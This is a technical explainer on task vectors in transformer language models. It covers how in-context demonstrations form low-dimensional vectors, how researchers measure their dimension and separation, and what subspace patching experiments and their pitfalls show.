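# Low-dimensional task vectors in transformers: how they form and why more demonstrations sharpen them

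## What is a task vector?

A task vector is a list of numbers, taken from inside a language model while it processes a prompt, that encodes the task illustrated by the prompt's examples. The idea comes from research on in-context learning, which is a model's ability to infer a task from examples in its prompt and perform it without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) documented this ability in OpenAI's GPT-3. The paper tested the model with no examples, one example, or as many as the prompt could hold, typically 10 to 100, and found that larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones did.

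A demonstration, or shot, is an example input paired with its output. An n-shot prompt contains n demonstrations followed by a query, the input that the model must answer. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) uses the prompt "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2,", which has three demonstrations and the query 2. Each output is 4 more than its input, so the correct answer is 6. The first pair would also fit "double it and subtract 1", but the second pair rules that out. Neither 4 nor 6 appears in the prompt, so the model has to do something equivalent to working out "add 4" from the pairs and applying it to 2. It is not obvious that the model does this in two separable steps, with "add 4" represented in one identifiable place between them.

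### Where a transformer could hold "add 4"

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, or, in this report, numbers and punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector. Each layer in a stack then computes an update to each vector and adds it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum at a token position the residual stream. Its value after a given layer is the hidden state. LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights, has 32 layers, and each hidden state is a vector of 4,096 numbers.

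At one position, the update in layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_{ℓj}

where m_ℓ is the output of a small network, the MLP, that works on each position separately, and a_{ℓj} is the output of attention head number j. Only the heads move information between positions. For position i, a head computes a weighted sum Σ_k A_{ik} v_k over the current and earlier positions k. The vector v_k is a linear transformation of what stands at position k, and the weights A_{ik} are positive and add up to 1. A second linear transformation turns the result into a_{ℓj}, which joins the residual stream.

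The model predicts the next token from the final hidden state at the last token position, which in the example is the comma after the 2. The comma itself carries no information about adding 4, so anything the demonstrations contribute must reach that position through attention heads. Heads in every layer might copy pieces of the demonstrations and combine them with the query, for instance by finding the demonstration whose input is nearest to 2 and adjusting its output. Then no hidden state would represent the task by itself. Alternatively, the heads could write something like "add 4" to the last position at an intermediate layer, for later layers to apply.

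*Latent Concept Disentanglement* reports the second arrangement in a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, trained only on such addition puzzles. A simple linear classifier could recover the offset from the output of the second layer's attention, and the answer formed in the MLP just after it. It is harder to determine whether large models trained on ordinary text work in a similar way. Two groups published experiments on this question in October 2023.

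### The two founding experiments

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts of the form "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They hypothesized that the first L layers compress the demonstrations into a vector θ at the final arrow, and that the remaining layers apply θ to the query. An ordinary run of the model cannot show this, because the final arrow has access to both the demonstrations and the query at every layer. To separate the two steps, they first ran the model on the demonstrations with a dummy query, such as "Plum", and saved the hidden state at the last arrow after layer L. They then ran it on the real query and an arrow, with no demonstrations, and replaced the arrow's hidden state at layer L with the saved one, a technique called activation patching. They chose L for each model on separate data, and the best choice was always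 an intermediate layer.

They tried 18 simple tasks with one-token answers (translation, grammar, letter manipulation, facts) on seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. The transplanted vector preserved about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Accuracy was 10 to 20% with neither demonstrations nor the vector.

Results for individual tasks and models vary widely around the averages. On naming a country's capital, LLaMA 13B scored 84% with the vector, nearly matching its 86% with demonstrations and far above its 17% with neither. On English-to-Spanish translation, Pythia 2.8B scored 26% with the vector and 76% with demonstrations. LLaMA 30B returned the first item of a list 96% of the time with neither the vector nor demonstrations, so that task is not a useful test of the vector in that model.

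In a harsher test, Hendel and colleagues kept demonstrations of one task in the prompt and patched in the vector of a conflicting task. For three pairs of tasks, the model's output followed the patched vector in 77%, 78% and 95% of cases. This is hard to reconcile with the piecemeal view, in which the later layers would keep using the demonstrations.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began from a similar observation. Averaging the last-token hidden state over many antonym prompts and adding the average to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, made it produce antonyms with no demonstrations, though only 24.3% of the time. They suspected that a few attention heads carried the useful part of that average. To find them, they:

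1. recorded each head's mean output at the last token over 100 ten-shot prompts for a task;
2. ran the model on prompts whose labels they had shuffled, so that the demonstrations no longer showed any rule;
3. replaced one head's output with its recorded mean and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose;
4. averaged that rise over tasks and ranked the heads by it.

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" selects the top 10 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads and sums their mean outputs for a task. This sum is the task's function vector, a task vector built from selected heads. The paper then adds it to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the model's layers.

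Over six tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy without demonstrations from 5.5% to 57.5%, compared with 9.5% for the plain hidden-state average. On prompts with shuffled labels, the function vector raised its accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8%. In Llama 2 70B, with 100 heads, accuracy without demonstrations rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, but dropping this filter changed little in GPT-J. The vectors also worked in text very unlike the prompts they came from. On sentences of the form 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 1.5% to 55.2%.

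Todd and colleagues use antonyms to argue that a task vector does more than push the model toward certain words. If adding a fixed vector v to the representation of "big" gave "small", then adding v to "small" would have to give "big" again, because antonyms run both ways. This requires 2v = 0, so no fixed shift can turn both words into their antonyms. Their vectors also lose nearly all effect when added in late layers, as expected if a task vector triggers computation in the layers above it and does not itself contain the answer.

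### How far one vector goes

Both teams worked with short, simple tasks. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, repeated the two methods on newer models and included tasks that depend on the whole input, such as reversing a list or removing its duplicates. The table gives some of their accuracies in percent. The "Demonstrations" column is for prompts with eight demonstrations, and both kinds of vector also come from eight-shot prompts:

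| Model and task | No demonstrations | Demonstrations | Patched hidden state | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, translation | 0.0 | 68.8 | 49.2 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, uppercase | 0.0 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reverse | 0.0 | 67.2 | 9.4 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, deduplicate | 0.0 | 76.6 | 9.4 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 1.6 | 71.1 | 53.1 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, uppercase | 0.0 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 50.8 |
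| Llama 3.1 8B, reverse | 0.0 | 48.4 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, deduplicate | 0.0 | 37.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Compressing demonstrations into a task vector works fairly well for translation and capitalization, but mostly fails for list operations, apart from deduplication with a function vector in Qwen3-8B. Part of the reason is how demonstrations change the output of a single attention head. Xiong and colleagues show that this output is exactly u = w·u′ + b, where u′ is what the head would produce if it could not attend to the demonstrations, w is the share of attention weight left for the other tokens, and b is the contribution of the demonstrations. A fixed added vector can replace b, but it cannot reproduce the rescaling of u′, which depends on the input.

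The existence of a task vector has to be checked for each task and model. Liu Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a model has formed a task vector if inserting it brings accuracy close to that of in-context learning and above that of the model with no demonstrations. What the vector contains also depends on how it is extracted. A patched hidden state includes everything present at that position, whereas a function vector contains only what the chosen heads wrote there. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, warn that such competing definitions have sometimes led to contradictory results. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, examine prompt by prompt how the heads assemble the vector from separate demonstrations.

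### The other "task vector"

Hendel and colleagues knowingly borrowed the term "task vector" from earlier work on editing model weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) defines a task vector as a model's weights after additional training on a task minus its weights before that training. Adding this vector to a model's weights gives the model the skill, and subtracting it removes the skill. Subtracting the vector for toxic text from GPT-2 Large reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. People also use these vectors to merge models. Each one has as many numbers as the model has weights, and applying it changes the model until someone reverses the edit. The task vectors in this report have only a few thousand numbers, form anew each time the model processes a prompt, and leave the weights unchanged.

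### Subspaces and projections

Hidden states lie in spaces of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but three dimensions are enough to explain the geometry needed here. Three marbles on a table in a room might have the coordinates (1, 2, 3), (4, 0, 3) and (2, 5, 3), where the last number is the height. Each position takes three numbers to write down, but subtracting the first position from the other two gives (3, −2, 0) and (1, 3, 0), which have no height component. These differences span a two-dimensional subspace of the room. The shared height of 3 is the height of the table and doesn't affect the differences between the marbles.

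Suppose a fly hovers at (2, 2, 4). The nearest point on the tabletop is directly below it, at (2, 2, 3). That point is the fly's projection onto the table, which discards the fly's height of 1 above it. In general, if the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span a subspace, the projection of a vector x onto that subspace is UUᵀx, where x is measured from a point on the surface being projected onto (here, the tabletop).

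Yan and colleagues compute the vector θ_k for task k by averaging the hidden states over many long sequences of that task, then subtracting the average over all tasks to remove the component they share. For K tasks, the task subspace is the span of θ₂ − θ₁, …, θ_K − θ₁.

The vectors for K tasks always fit in a space of at most K − 1 dimensions. Three task vectors, for example, always lie in a plane. A task subspace is therefore notably small only if its dimension is well below both K − 1 and the size of the hidden state.

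### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of task vectors often run together three statements that can be true or false independently.

One claim is that a task has a vector, meaning that putting a single vector into the model, without demonstrations, makes it do the task. The 2023 experiments test this claim and strongly support it for simple tasks.

Another claim is that the vectors of many tasks share a small subspace. Neither founding paper measured this, but Todd and colleagues ran a related experiment in vector addition. They took the vector for "give the capital of the first country in the list", added the one for "copy the last item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when given ten demonstrations. If four task vectors formed an exact parallelogram,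 their differences would span two dimensions rather than three, so this success suggests some shared structure. However, the same method reached only 6% on a version with English-to-French translation, compared with 45% with demonstrations, so the experiment is limited evidence for a subspace shared by many tasks.

Hendel and colleagues do have some evidence for the remaining claim, that vectors of different tasks lie apart. They made 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, varying the demonstrations and the dummy query, and found that vectors of the same task lay closer together than vectors of different tasks. They also used t-SNE to draw a two-dimensional map, in which every task forms its own cluster. But t-SNE is designed to keep neighbors together and distorts larger distances, so we cannot use the map to determine how many dimensions the tasks need.

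How easily tasks can be told apart does not depend only on how many dimensions their vectors occupy. Twenty tasks with perpendicular directions would be very easy to tell apart and would span 19 dimensions, the most that twenty tasks can. All twenty could instead lie along one line, with the vectors from individual prompts scattered so widely that neighboring tasks overlap. Separation depends as much on this scatter as on the distance between the tasks' averages. Adding demonstrations to a prompt could therefore make tasks easier to distinguish either by moving the averages apart or by bringing each task's vectors closer to their own average.

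## How are dimension and disentanglement measured?

Researchers measure task vectors by reducing thousands of hidden states to a dimension or a separation score. Their initial choices affect every number they compute afterward.

### From hidden states to task vectors

A task vector, as defined above, is a task's average hidden state minus the average over all tasks: θ_k = h̄_k − (h̄_1 + … + h̄_K)/K. Researchers must choose a token position and a layer before averaging.

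The position must be one where the model has read the demonstrations and is about to predict an output, usually the last token. Yan and colleagues trained small transformers on synthetic sequences. They averaged over 1,024 sequences per task and a window of about 15 to 30 late positions, by which point the sequence leaves little doubt about the task.

The choice of layer matters at least as much. Yan and colleagues use a band of middle layers, where the task subspace accounts for most of the variation in the hidden states of held-out sequences. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, 2026) patch the whole hidden state of Llama 3 8B one layer at a time and choose layer 30 of 32. Hidden states so close to the output probably encode much of the answer as well as the task, so their subspace is not directly comparable with one from a middle layer.

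Averaging over a task's prompts removes what is specific to each prompt's demonstrations and query. It keeps what the prompts share, including their format and typical answer words, so comparing tasks fairly requires using the same format for all of them.

Subtracting the average over tasks can greatly change the cosine similarity between two vectors, which is the cosine of the angle between them. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in almost the same direction and have a similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a similarity of −1.

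### Counting dimensions

The standard tool is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which centred vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction is a principal component, and its explained variance is the share of the centred vectors' total squared length that lies along it.

The centred task vectors (−3, 0, 0.1), (0, 0, −0.2) and (3, 0, 0.1) have linear dimension 2, because no single line contains all three. Their squared first coordinates sum to 18 and their squared third coordinates sum to 0.06. The products of the first and third coordinates sum to zero, so the coordinate axes are the principal components, and the first explains 18/18.06, or 99.7%, of the variance. Counting the components needed for 99% of the variance therefore gives a dimension of 1.

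The participation ratio avoids a threshold. If λ_i is the variance along component i, the ratio is

D = (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i²

It equals r when r components share the variance equally, and it is 1.007 in the example. Haolin Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) call it the effective dimension in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) also use it in *The Geometry of Prompting*, and note that it roughly matches the number of components that explain 80 to 90% of the variance. The effective dimension will therefore usually be lower than a count based on a 98% threshold.

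Centred task vectors for K tasks span at most K − 1 dimensions, because they add up to zero and so any one of them is minus the sum of the others. A count of 2 dimensions would be informative for a hundred tasks, but Yan and colleagues check the basic properties of task vectors with K = 3, where centring alone limits the count to 2.

A better baseline is a set of K random vectors of equal length. In a space of thousands of dimensions, these are nearly perpendicular, and after centring their variance is spread almost evenly over K − 1 components. Real task vectors are low-dimensional to the extent that their variance is more concentrated than this. Their exact linear dimension is not very informative, because sampling error adds a little variation in every direction and almost always raises the dimension to K − 1.

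PCA can also be run on individual prompts instead of task averages, but then the largest variation may have nothing to do with the task. For example, if two prompts of task A have hidden states (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and two of task B have (10, −1) and (−10, −1), the first coordinate explains 99% of the variance but contains no information about the task.

Tang and colleagues instead look for directions in which hidden states vary together with a target. They stack n hidden states as the rows of a matrix H and the matching targets as the rows of Y, then compute the cross-covariance C = HᵀY/n. If the target is 1 for task A and −1 for task B, the four prompts above give C = (0, 1), so only the second coordinate covaries with the task. Singular value decomposition factors C into UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states, and the singular values σ_i on the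 diagonal of Σ measure how strongly the hidden states vary with the targets along each direction. They keep the smallest number r of directions for which σ_1² + … + σ_r² reaches 98% of the total.

For 34 relations between words, such as country and capital, this gives only 68 to 73 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions. However, 34 centred task vectors could span at most 33 dimensions, and if Y recorded only which relation each prompt illustrated, C would have at most 34 nonzero singular values. The subspace must therefore contain something besides the identity of the relation, most likely information about the answers.

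Two subspaces of equal dimension can point in different directions. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares subspaces from different layers of Llama models by the mean squared cosine of their principal angles. If the columns of U and W are orthonormal bases for two r-dimensional subspaces, this score is the sum of the squared entries of UᵀW, divided by r. Identical subspaces score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. Two random subspaces of a d-dimensional space score r/d on average, which is close to 0 when d is much larger than r, so a score near 0 is weak evidence on its own that a model represents two things separately.

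### Linear and intrinsic dimension

Linear dimension is the number of directions needed to contain a set of vectors. Intrinsic dimension is the number of parameters needed to locate a point on a curve or surface. The three vectors in the PCA example all lie on the curve z = x²/30 − 0.2, with y = 0. If the vectors for a whole family of tasks lay on this curve, x alone would identify each task, so the intrinsic dimension would be 1, while the linear dimension would be 2. A corkscrew has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a linear dimension of 3, and a curve that keeps turning in new directions can have a linear dimension in the hundreds.

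Estimating intrinsic dimension requires many tasks, close enough together for neighbouring vectors to reveal the local shape. Three points cannot establish that the vectors lie on a smooth curve, since such a curve can pass through any finite set of points.

Yan and colleagues define the local intrinsic dimension, d₀, as the number of independent directions in which small changes to the latent task can move the correct next-token distribution. For rolls of a six-sided die with an unknown bias, d₀ is 5 because the six probabilities must add up to 1. The task vectors of three particular dice span at most two dimensions. Yan and colleagues prove that a model cannot keep its hidden states close to the task subspace and predict accurately for all nearby tasks when d₀ is much larger than the dimension of that subspace. The proof assumes that the model's predictions change smoothly with its hidden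 states.

### Separation between tasks

Representations are disentangled by a factor if they cluster by it regardless of the other factors. A claim of disentanglement means little unless it specifies the factor and the measure, because different measures can give conflicting results.

One simple method compares the average cosine similarity between prompts from the same task with the average between prompts from different tasks. The tasks are well separated if the first is high and the second is low. However, K centred task vectors of equal length always have an average pairwise similarity of −1/(K − 1), so a value of −0.5 for three tasks does not mean that the model represents them as opposites.

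Cosine similarity can also miss a small but reliable difference. For the four prompts with coordinates ±10 and ±1, the sign of the second coordinate always identifies the task. But the average similarity is −0.98 within tasks and −0.01 between them, which suggests that the tasks do not cluster.

A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained to predict a factor such as the task from the hidden state, would detect this. Probes have the opposite weakness. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can usually fit any labelling of a few thousand points, so only its accuracy on held-out prompts counts.

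Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, use probes to score a subspace that supposedly represents a concept:

| Score | What the probe measures | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | accuracy on the concept inside the subspace | high |
| Leakage | accuracy on the concept outside it | low |
| Purity | error rate on another concept inside the subspace | high |
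| Interference | error rate on another concept outside it | low |

They use separate data to find the subspace, train the probe and test it. In BERT, an older Google language model, they compared two methods of finding a subspace for the gender of people in short biographies. Both methods reached the highest possible retention, but one left almost no gender information outside its subspace and the other left a great deal. A model can hold the same information in several places, so a probe may be able to read the task from more than one subspace.

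Yan and colleagues divide up the variance of the hidden states instead. Let μ_{k,a} be the average hidden state for task k when the current token is a. They write it as

μ_{k,a} = μ + θ_k + ν_a + (interaction)

where μ is the overall average, θ_k depends only on the task and ν_a only on the token. As a one-dimensional example, suppose that task A has averages of 1 and 3 for two tokens, and task B has 5 and 11. The overall average is 5, the task effects are −3 and 3, and the token effects are −2 and 2. Adding these up predicts 0, 4, 6 and 10, so each prediction is off by 1. The task explains 64% of the variance between the four averages, the token 29%, and their interaction 7%. With 7 in place of 11 there would be no interaction, and changing the task would shift the average by the same amount for both tokens.

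Yan and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on Markov chains, sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. The interaction explained less than 0.1% of this variance at the earliest layer and 51% at the last. When they added the model's own output scores as an explanatory variable, the scores accounted for nearly all of the interaction in the late layers. The last layers were evidently computing the next token, which depends on the task and the current token together. This is a good reason to extract task vectors from middle layers.

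Manifold capacity depends on the shape of whole clouds of hidden states. Kirsanov and colleagues group the hidden states of sentences into clouds by category and describe capacity as roughly the number of classes a linear classifier can decode per dimension. Capacity is higher when the clouds are small, have few dimensions or are conveniently arranged. The researchers measure a cloud's dimension by its participation ratio and its radius by the largest distance between two of its points.

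Each sentence in their dataset has labels for sentiment, topic and intent, so the same hidden states form three different sets of clouds, with three different capacities. A reported capacity therefore needs to come with the factor it was measured for. These factors are also distinct from the task, so a model could separate joyful from sad sentences very well without separating the task "name the sentiment" from "name the topic".

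### Separability and alignment

Good separation inside the model does not guarantee good answers, because the model scores tokens along fixed directions. Each token v in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector E_v, and the model predicts the token with the largest inner product E_v·h, where h is the final hidden state. Haolin Yang and colleagues use this to split classification accuracy into two parts.

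Suppose that n queries have labels A or B. The separability of their hidden states along a direction u is the share that falls on the correct side of zero:

S(u) = (1/n) [number of A queries with u·h ≥ 0 + number of B queries with u·h < 0]

The maximum separability S* is the largest value of S(u) over all directions. Haolin Yang and colleagues prove that the model's accuracy is at most S*. If A and B were the only tokens, the model would choose A whenever (E_A − E_B)·h ≥ 0, so its accuracy would be S(u) for the direction of E_A − E_B, which is at most S*. Adding other tokens to the vocabulary can only turn correct answers into wrong ones.

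The accuracy reaches S* if E_A − E_B points in the best separating direction (directional alignment) and no other token outscores both labels (output alignment). For example, suppose that the A queries have hidden states (−1, 2) and (1, 2), and the B queries have (−1, −2) and (1, −2). Separability along the vertical axis is 100%, but if E_A − E_B is horizontal, the model gets only half of the queries right.

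Checking every direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is infeasible, so Haolin Yang and colleagues train a logistic classifier on half of the hidden states and use its accuracy on the other half as an estimate of S*. The theorem does not cover this estimate, because the classifier may miss the best direction and its boundary does not have to pass through zero, which the definition requires. For output alignment, they apply the unembedding vectors directly to the hidden states of each layer and record the accuracy. For directional alignment, they use several substitute measures, such as the share of variance along E_A − E_B, or the distance between the two label averages along that direction divided by the spread within labels.

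Like manifold capacity, these measures concern the labels within one task. They are still useful for studying task vectors, because a vector may work by improving alignment in hidden states that were already separable. Haolin Yang and colleagues explain most of the benefit of demonstrations in Llama 2 70B this way.

### Patching a subspace

All of these measures are correlational. A probe may read the task from a direction that the model never uses. To test for use, researchers run the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, for example with shuffled labels, and copy only part of the hidden state from one run to the other. If P is the projection onto the subspace, the patched state is

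h_patched = h_corrupted + P(h_clean − h_corrupted)

Replacing P with I − P, where I is the identity matrix, patches everything outside the subspace (its complement). Tang and colleagues report the recovery rate, which is the rise in accuracy from the patch divided by the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy. If accuracy is 20% on corrupted prompts, 80% on clean prompts and 65% after the patch, the recovery rate is 45/60, or 75%. A subspace that carries the task should have a high recovery rate, and its complement should have a low one. They find this pattern for word relations in Llama 3 8B.

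Researchers also patch other subspaces of the same dimension, to check whether any change of that size would have the same effect. They usually choose a random subspace, but this is a weak control because patching it hardly changes the hidden state. On average, a random r-dimensional subspace contains only r/d of a d-dimensional vector's squared length, or 1.8% for 73 dimensions out of 4,096.

An experiment outside in-context learning shows why the choice of control matters. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) copies eight-dimensional components from the original Qwen3-8B into a version trained further with reinforcement learning. Patching the subspace under study lowered accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, by 16.7 percentage points. Patching a random subspace raised accuracy by 0.6 points, while patching the top eight principal components lowered it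 by 5.0. The whole effect looks specific to the chosen subspace when compared with the random control, but the PCA control suggests that part of it could come from disturbing any high-variance directions.

Other controls are stricter. Tang and colleagues use a subspace from an unrelated task, and Yan and colleagues keep the same plane but assign the vectors to the wrong tasks. They steered their Markov-chain model toward a chosen mixture of three tasks and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its output and the correct prediction for that mixture. KL divergence is 0 for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. Steering with the correct assignments reduced it from 0.23 to 0.06, while with the wrong assignments it was between 0.14 and 0.20. The position within the plane therefore matters, which a comparison with a random plane could not have shown.

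### The subspace-patching illusion

A successful patch can still be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that turns a number x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output does not depend on h₁. It would change if h₂ did, but h₂ is always 0, so only h₃ carries the input to the output.

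Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch seems to have transferred the input, although it did not change h₃, which normally transmits it. The difference between the inputs in h₁, which has no effect on the output, activated h₂, which is normally dormant.

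Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the correct next word is Mary. They used gradient descent to search for a direction that encodes which name comes first, once inside the MLP of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name over the other. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name.

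| Patch | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that place | −8% | 124% |
| The direction from the search | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

The "disconnected part" in the MLP is the part that its output weights map to zero. Removing this part should make no difference to a genuine representation, but in the MLP, removing it eliminates most of the effect. Patching the entire MLP does not help, so the successful direction was mostly an artifact. Such directions are easy to find because the MLP has 3,072 hidden values and only 768 outputs, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions disconnected. The search succeeded even after Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. The illusion also appeared with 100-dimensional subspaces, not only with single directions.

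The residual stream is less vulnerable because every update to a token position passes through it, and no earlier component can bypass the patch there. After layer 8, every direction can affect at least one later component, so the disconnected part in that column is disconnected only from three important attention heads.

The strength of this argument is open to dispute. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their toy network are artificial, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the one that transmits the input. They answer that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends subspace patching on other grounds. Its method looks for subspaces that depend on one another as little as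 possible, without optimizing the effect of a patch. If two subspaces vary independently, taking the contents of each from a different run and combining them should give a hidden state much like those the model normally produces. The illusory direction fails this condition because h₁ and h₃ always move together.

The same reasoning applies to task vectors. Replacing the task component should leave a fairly normal hidden state if task and token interact weakly. If they interact strongly, as in the last layers of the Markov-chain model, the result may be unlike anything the model has processed before. Tang and colleagues avoid the riskiest combination by patching the residual stream and choosing their subspace by covariance. A subspace found by optimizing the model's output deserves more suspicion, even when a random control has no effect.

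### Matching the whole output distribution

Most work on task vectors judges a vector by accuracy, which depends only on the model's top answer. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a vector meant to replace demonstrations should reproduce all the probabilities that the demonstrations would have produced. They measure the discrepancy as

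d_NTP = E_x [ Σ_c P_icl(c | x) log( P_icl(c | x) / P_tv(c | x) ) ]

where P_icl is the model's output distribution with demonstrations, P_tv is its distribution with the task vector, c runs over the possible labels and E_x is the average over queries. The expression in brackets is the KL divergence.

Suppose demonstrations lead the model to give "positive" a probability of 60% and "negative" 40%. A vector that gives 62% and 38% has a divergence below 0.001 from this distribution, while one that gives 99% and 1% has a divergence of about 1.2. Accuracy is the same in all three settings because the model gives the same answer.

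Kwon and colleagues tested four ways of extracting task vectors, including function vectors and patched hidden states, on four text-classification datasets with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They drew 20 random sets of 30 demonstrations. Lower d_NTP correlated with higher accuracy in every case, and most correlations had a magnitude above 0.6. Computing d_NTP doesn't require correct labels for the test queries, which makes it easy to use.

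d_NTP has limits as a test of whether a vector encodes the task. Its probabilities cover only the permitted labels, so it does not penalize a vector that makes the model favour an unrelated word. It would also give a worse score to a vector that corrected mistakes the model makes with demonstrations than to one that copied them. The method that Kwon and colleagues designed to lower d_NTP fits a linear map from the hidden state without demonstrations to the change that demonstrations cause, so each query receives its own vector instead of one fixed vector for the task. This improved average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier methods across eight datasets and five models, but part of the improvement may come from information about the query that a single task vector could not contain.

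## What shape do task vectors take when the task is set by a number?

Tasks set by a number have a natural order that their task vectors can be compared with, unlike tasks such as "give the antonym" and "give the capital". "Add 4" comes between "add 3" and "add 5", and a model that represents the number itself might keep its task vectors in the same order. Researchers have looked for this order in a tiny transformer trained only on such tasks and in a large language model. The vectors for "add k" lie almost exactly on a line in the tiny model, but take up six dimensions in each of the three attention heads that matter most in the large one.

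### A line in a two-layer transformer

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, by Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues, reports the experiments on the tiny model, along with others on two-step geography puzzles in a large model. The tiny model's hidden states are vectors of 128 numbers. Every integer is a separate token, so the model starts training with no information that 5 comes between 4 and 6 and has to learn any such structure from the addition puzzles.

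Hong and colleagues trained models on 4, 8 or 16 tasks, each set by a different offset. The offsets start at 1 and go up in steps of 3, so four tasks use the offsets 1, 4, 7 and 10, and 16 tasks use offsets up to 46. All the models reached about 100% accuracy.

To find where the offset first becomes readable, they ran linear probes on a model with only two offsets, at four places from the output of the first MLP to the output of the second. The offset first became readable at the output of the second layer's attention. They therefore took this output at the last position, averaged it over 200 sequences with the same offset, and used the average as the task vector. Because that layer has a single head, the task vector is in effect a function vector built from one head.

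In all three models, the first principal component explained more than 99.9% of the variance between task vectors, and the task vectors were ordered along it by offset, from lowest to highest. If the variance were spread evenly over all available dimensions, the first component would explain about 33% with 4 tasks, 14% with 8 and 7% with 16. The straight line is therefore most striking with 16 offsets, where the task vectors could have varied along 15 dimensions.

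Vectors can lie on a line in the right order without being evenly spaced. The vectors for 1, 4, 7 and 10 might sit at positions 0, 1, 2 and 50, for example. Hong and colleagues tested the spacing by steering. If t₁ and t_K are the task vectors for the lowest and highest offsets, k₁ and k_K, they inserted the mixture

(1 − β) t₁ + β t_K

and checked whether the model added (1 − β)k₁ + βk_K. With offsets from 1 to 10 and β = 1/3, it should add 4. If the vectors sat at 0, 1, 2 and 50, this mixture would land at 16.7, nowhere near the vector for 4. In the experiment, the model's top answer usually matched the intended offset, and the intended answer was among its top three nearly 100% of the time, for every β they tried. The misses were probably near neighbours of the right answer, which would mean that the spacing is close to even but not perfect. Steering also shows that the model uses this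 line, which the probes could not establish.

### Circles and rectangles

Integers are discrete, so Hong and colleagues also designed tasks with a continuous parameter. In one, the model reads a sequence of points on a circle around the origin and predicts the next point. The radius, between 1 and 4, is fixed within each sequence. The angle between successive points is random and repeats two, three or four times before a new one replaces it, and the points may run clockwise or counterclockwise. The model has to keep track of the radius while the angles vary.

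They trained models on 16, 32 and 64 radii, then computed task vectors for 24 radii spaced evenly from 1 to 4. Two principal components explained 97.05% of the variance with 16 training radii, 96.44% with 32 and 93.68% with 64. If the variance were spread evenly over the 23 available dimensions, two components would explain about 9%. The vectors lay along a smooth curve in order of radius. Because the training radii were random, nearly all of the 24 test radii must have been new to the model, so the curve also covers values between those it trained on.

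The curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because a single number sets this task, but it spans two linear dimensions because it bends. It is still unexplained why it bends when the vectors for add-k lie along a straight line.

Steering also worked on this task. The distance of the model's output from the origin shows which radius the model is using. When the researchers inserted mixtures of the task vectors for the smallest and largest radii, this distance was closer to the intended intermediate radius than to either extreme. This test is looser than the one for add-k, because an output can be closer to the target than to either extreme and still miss it. The result is still informative, because a mixture of two points on a bent curve lies off the curve, where the model may have no task vectors of its own.

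The vectors encode direction as well as radius. In a model trained on 32 radii, clockwise and counterclockwise sequences produced two separate curves, and two components explained 89.1% of the variance of both sets together. Averaging over clockwise sequences keeps whatever they share, including their direction.

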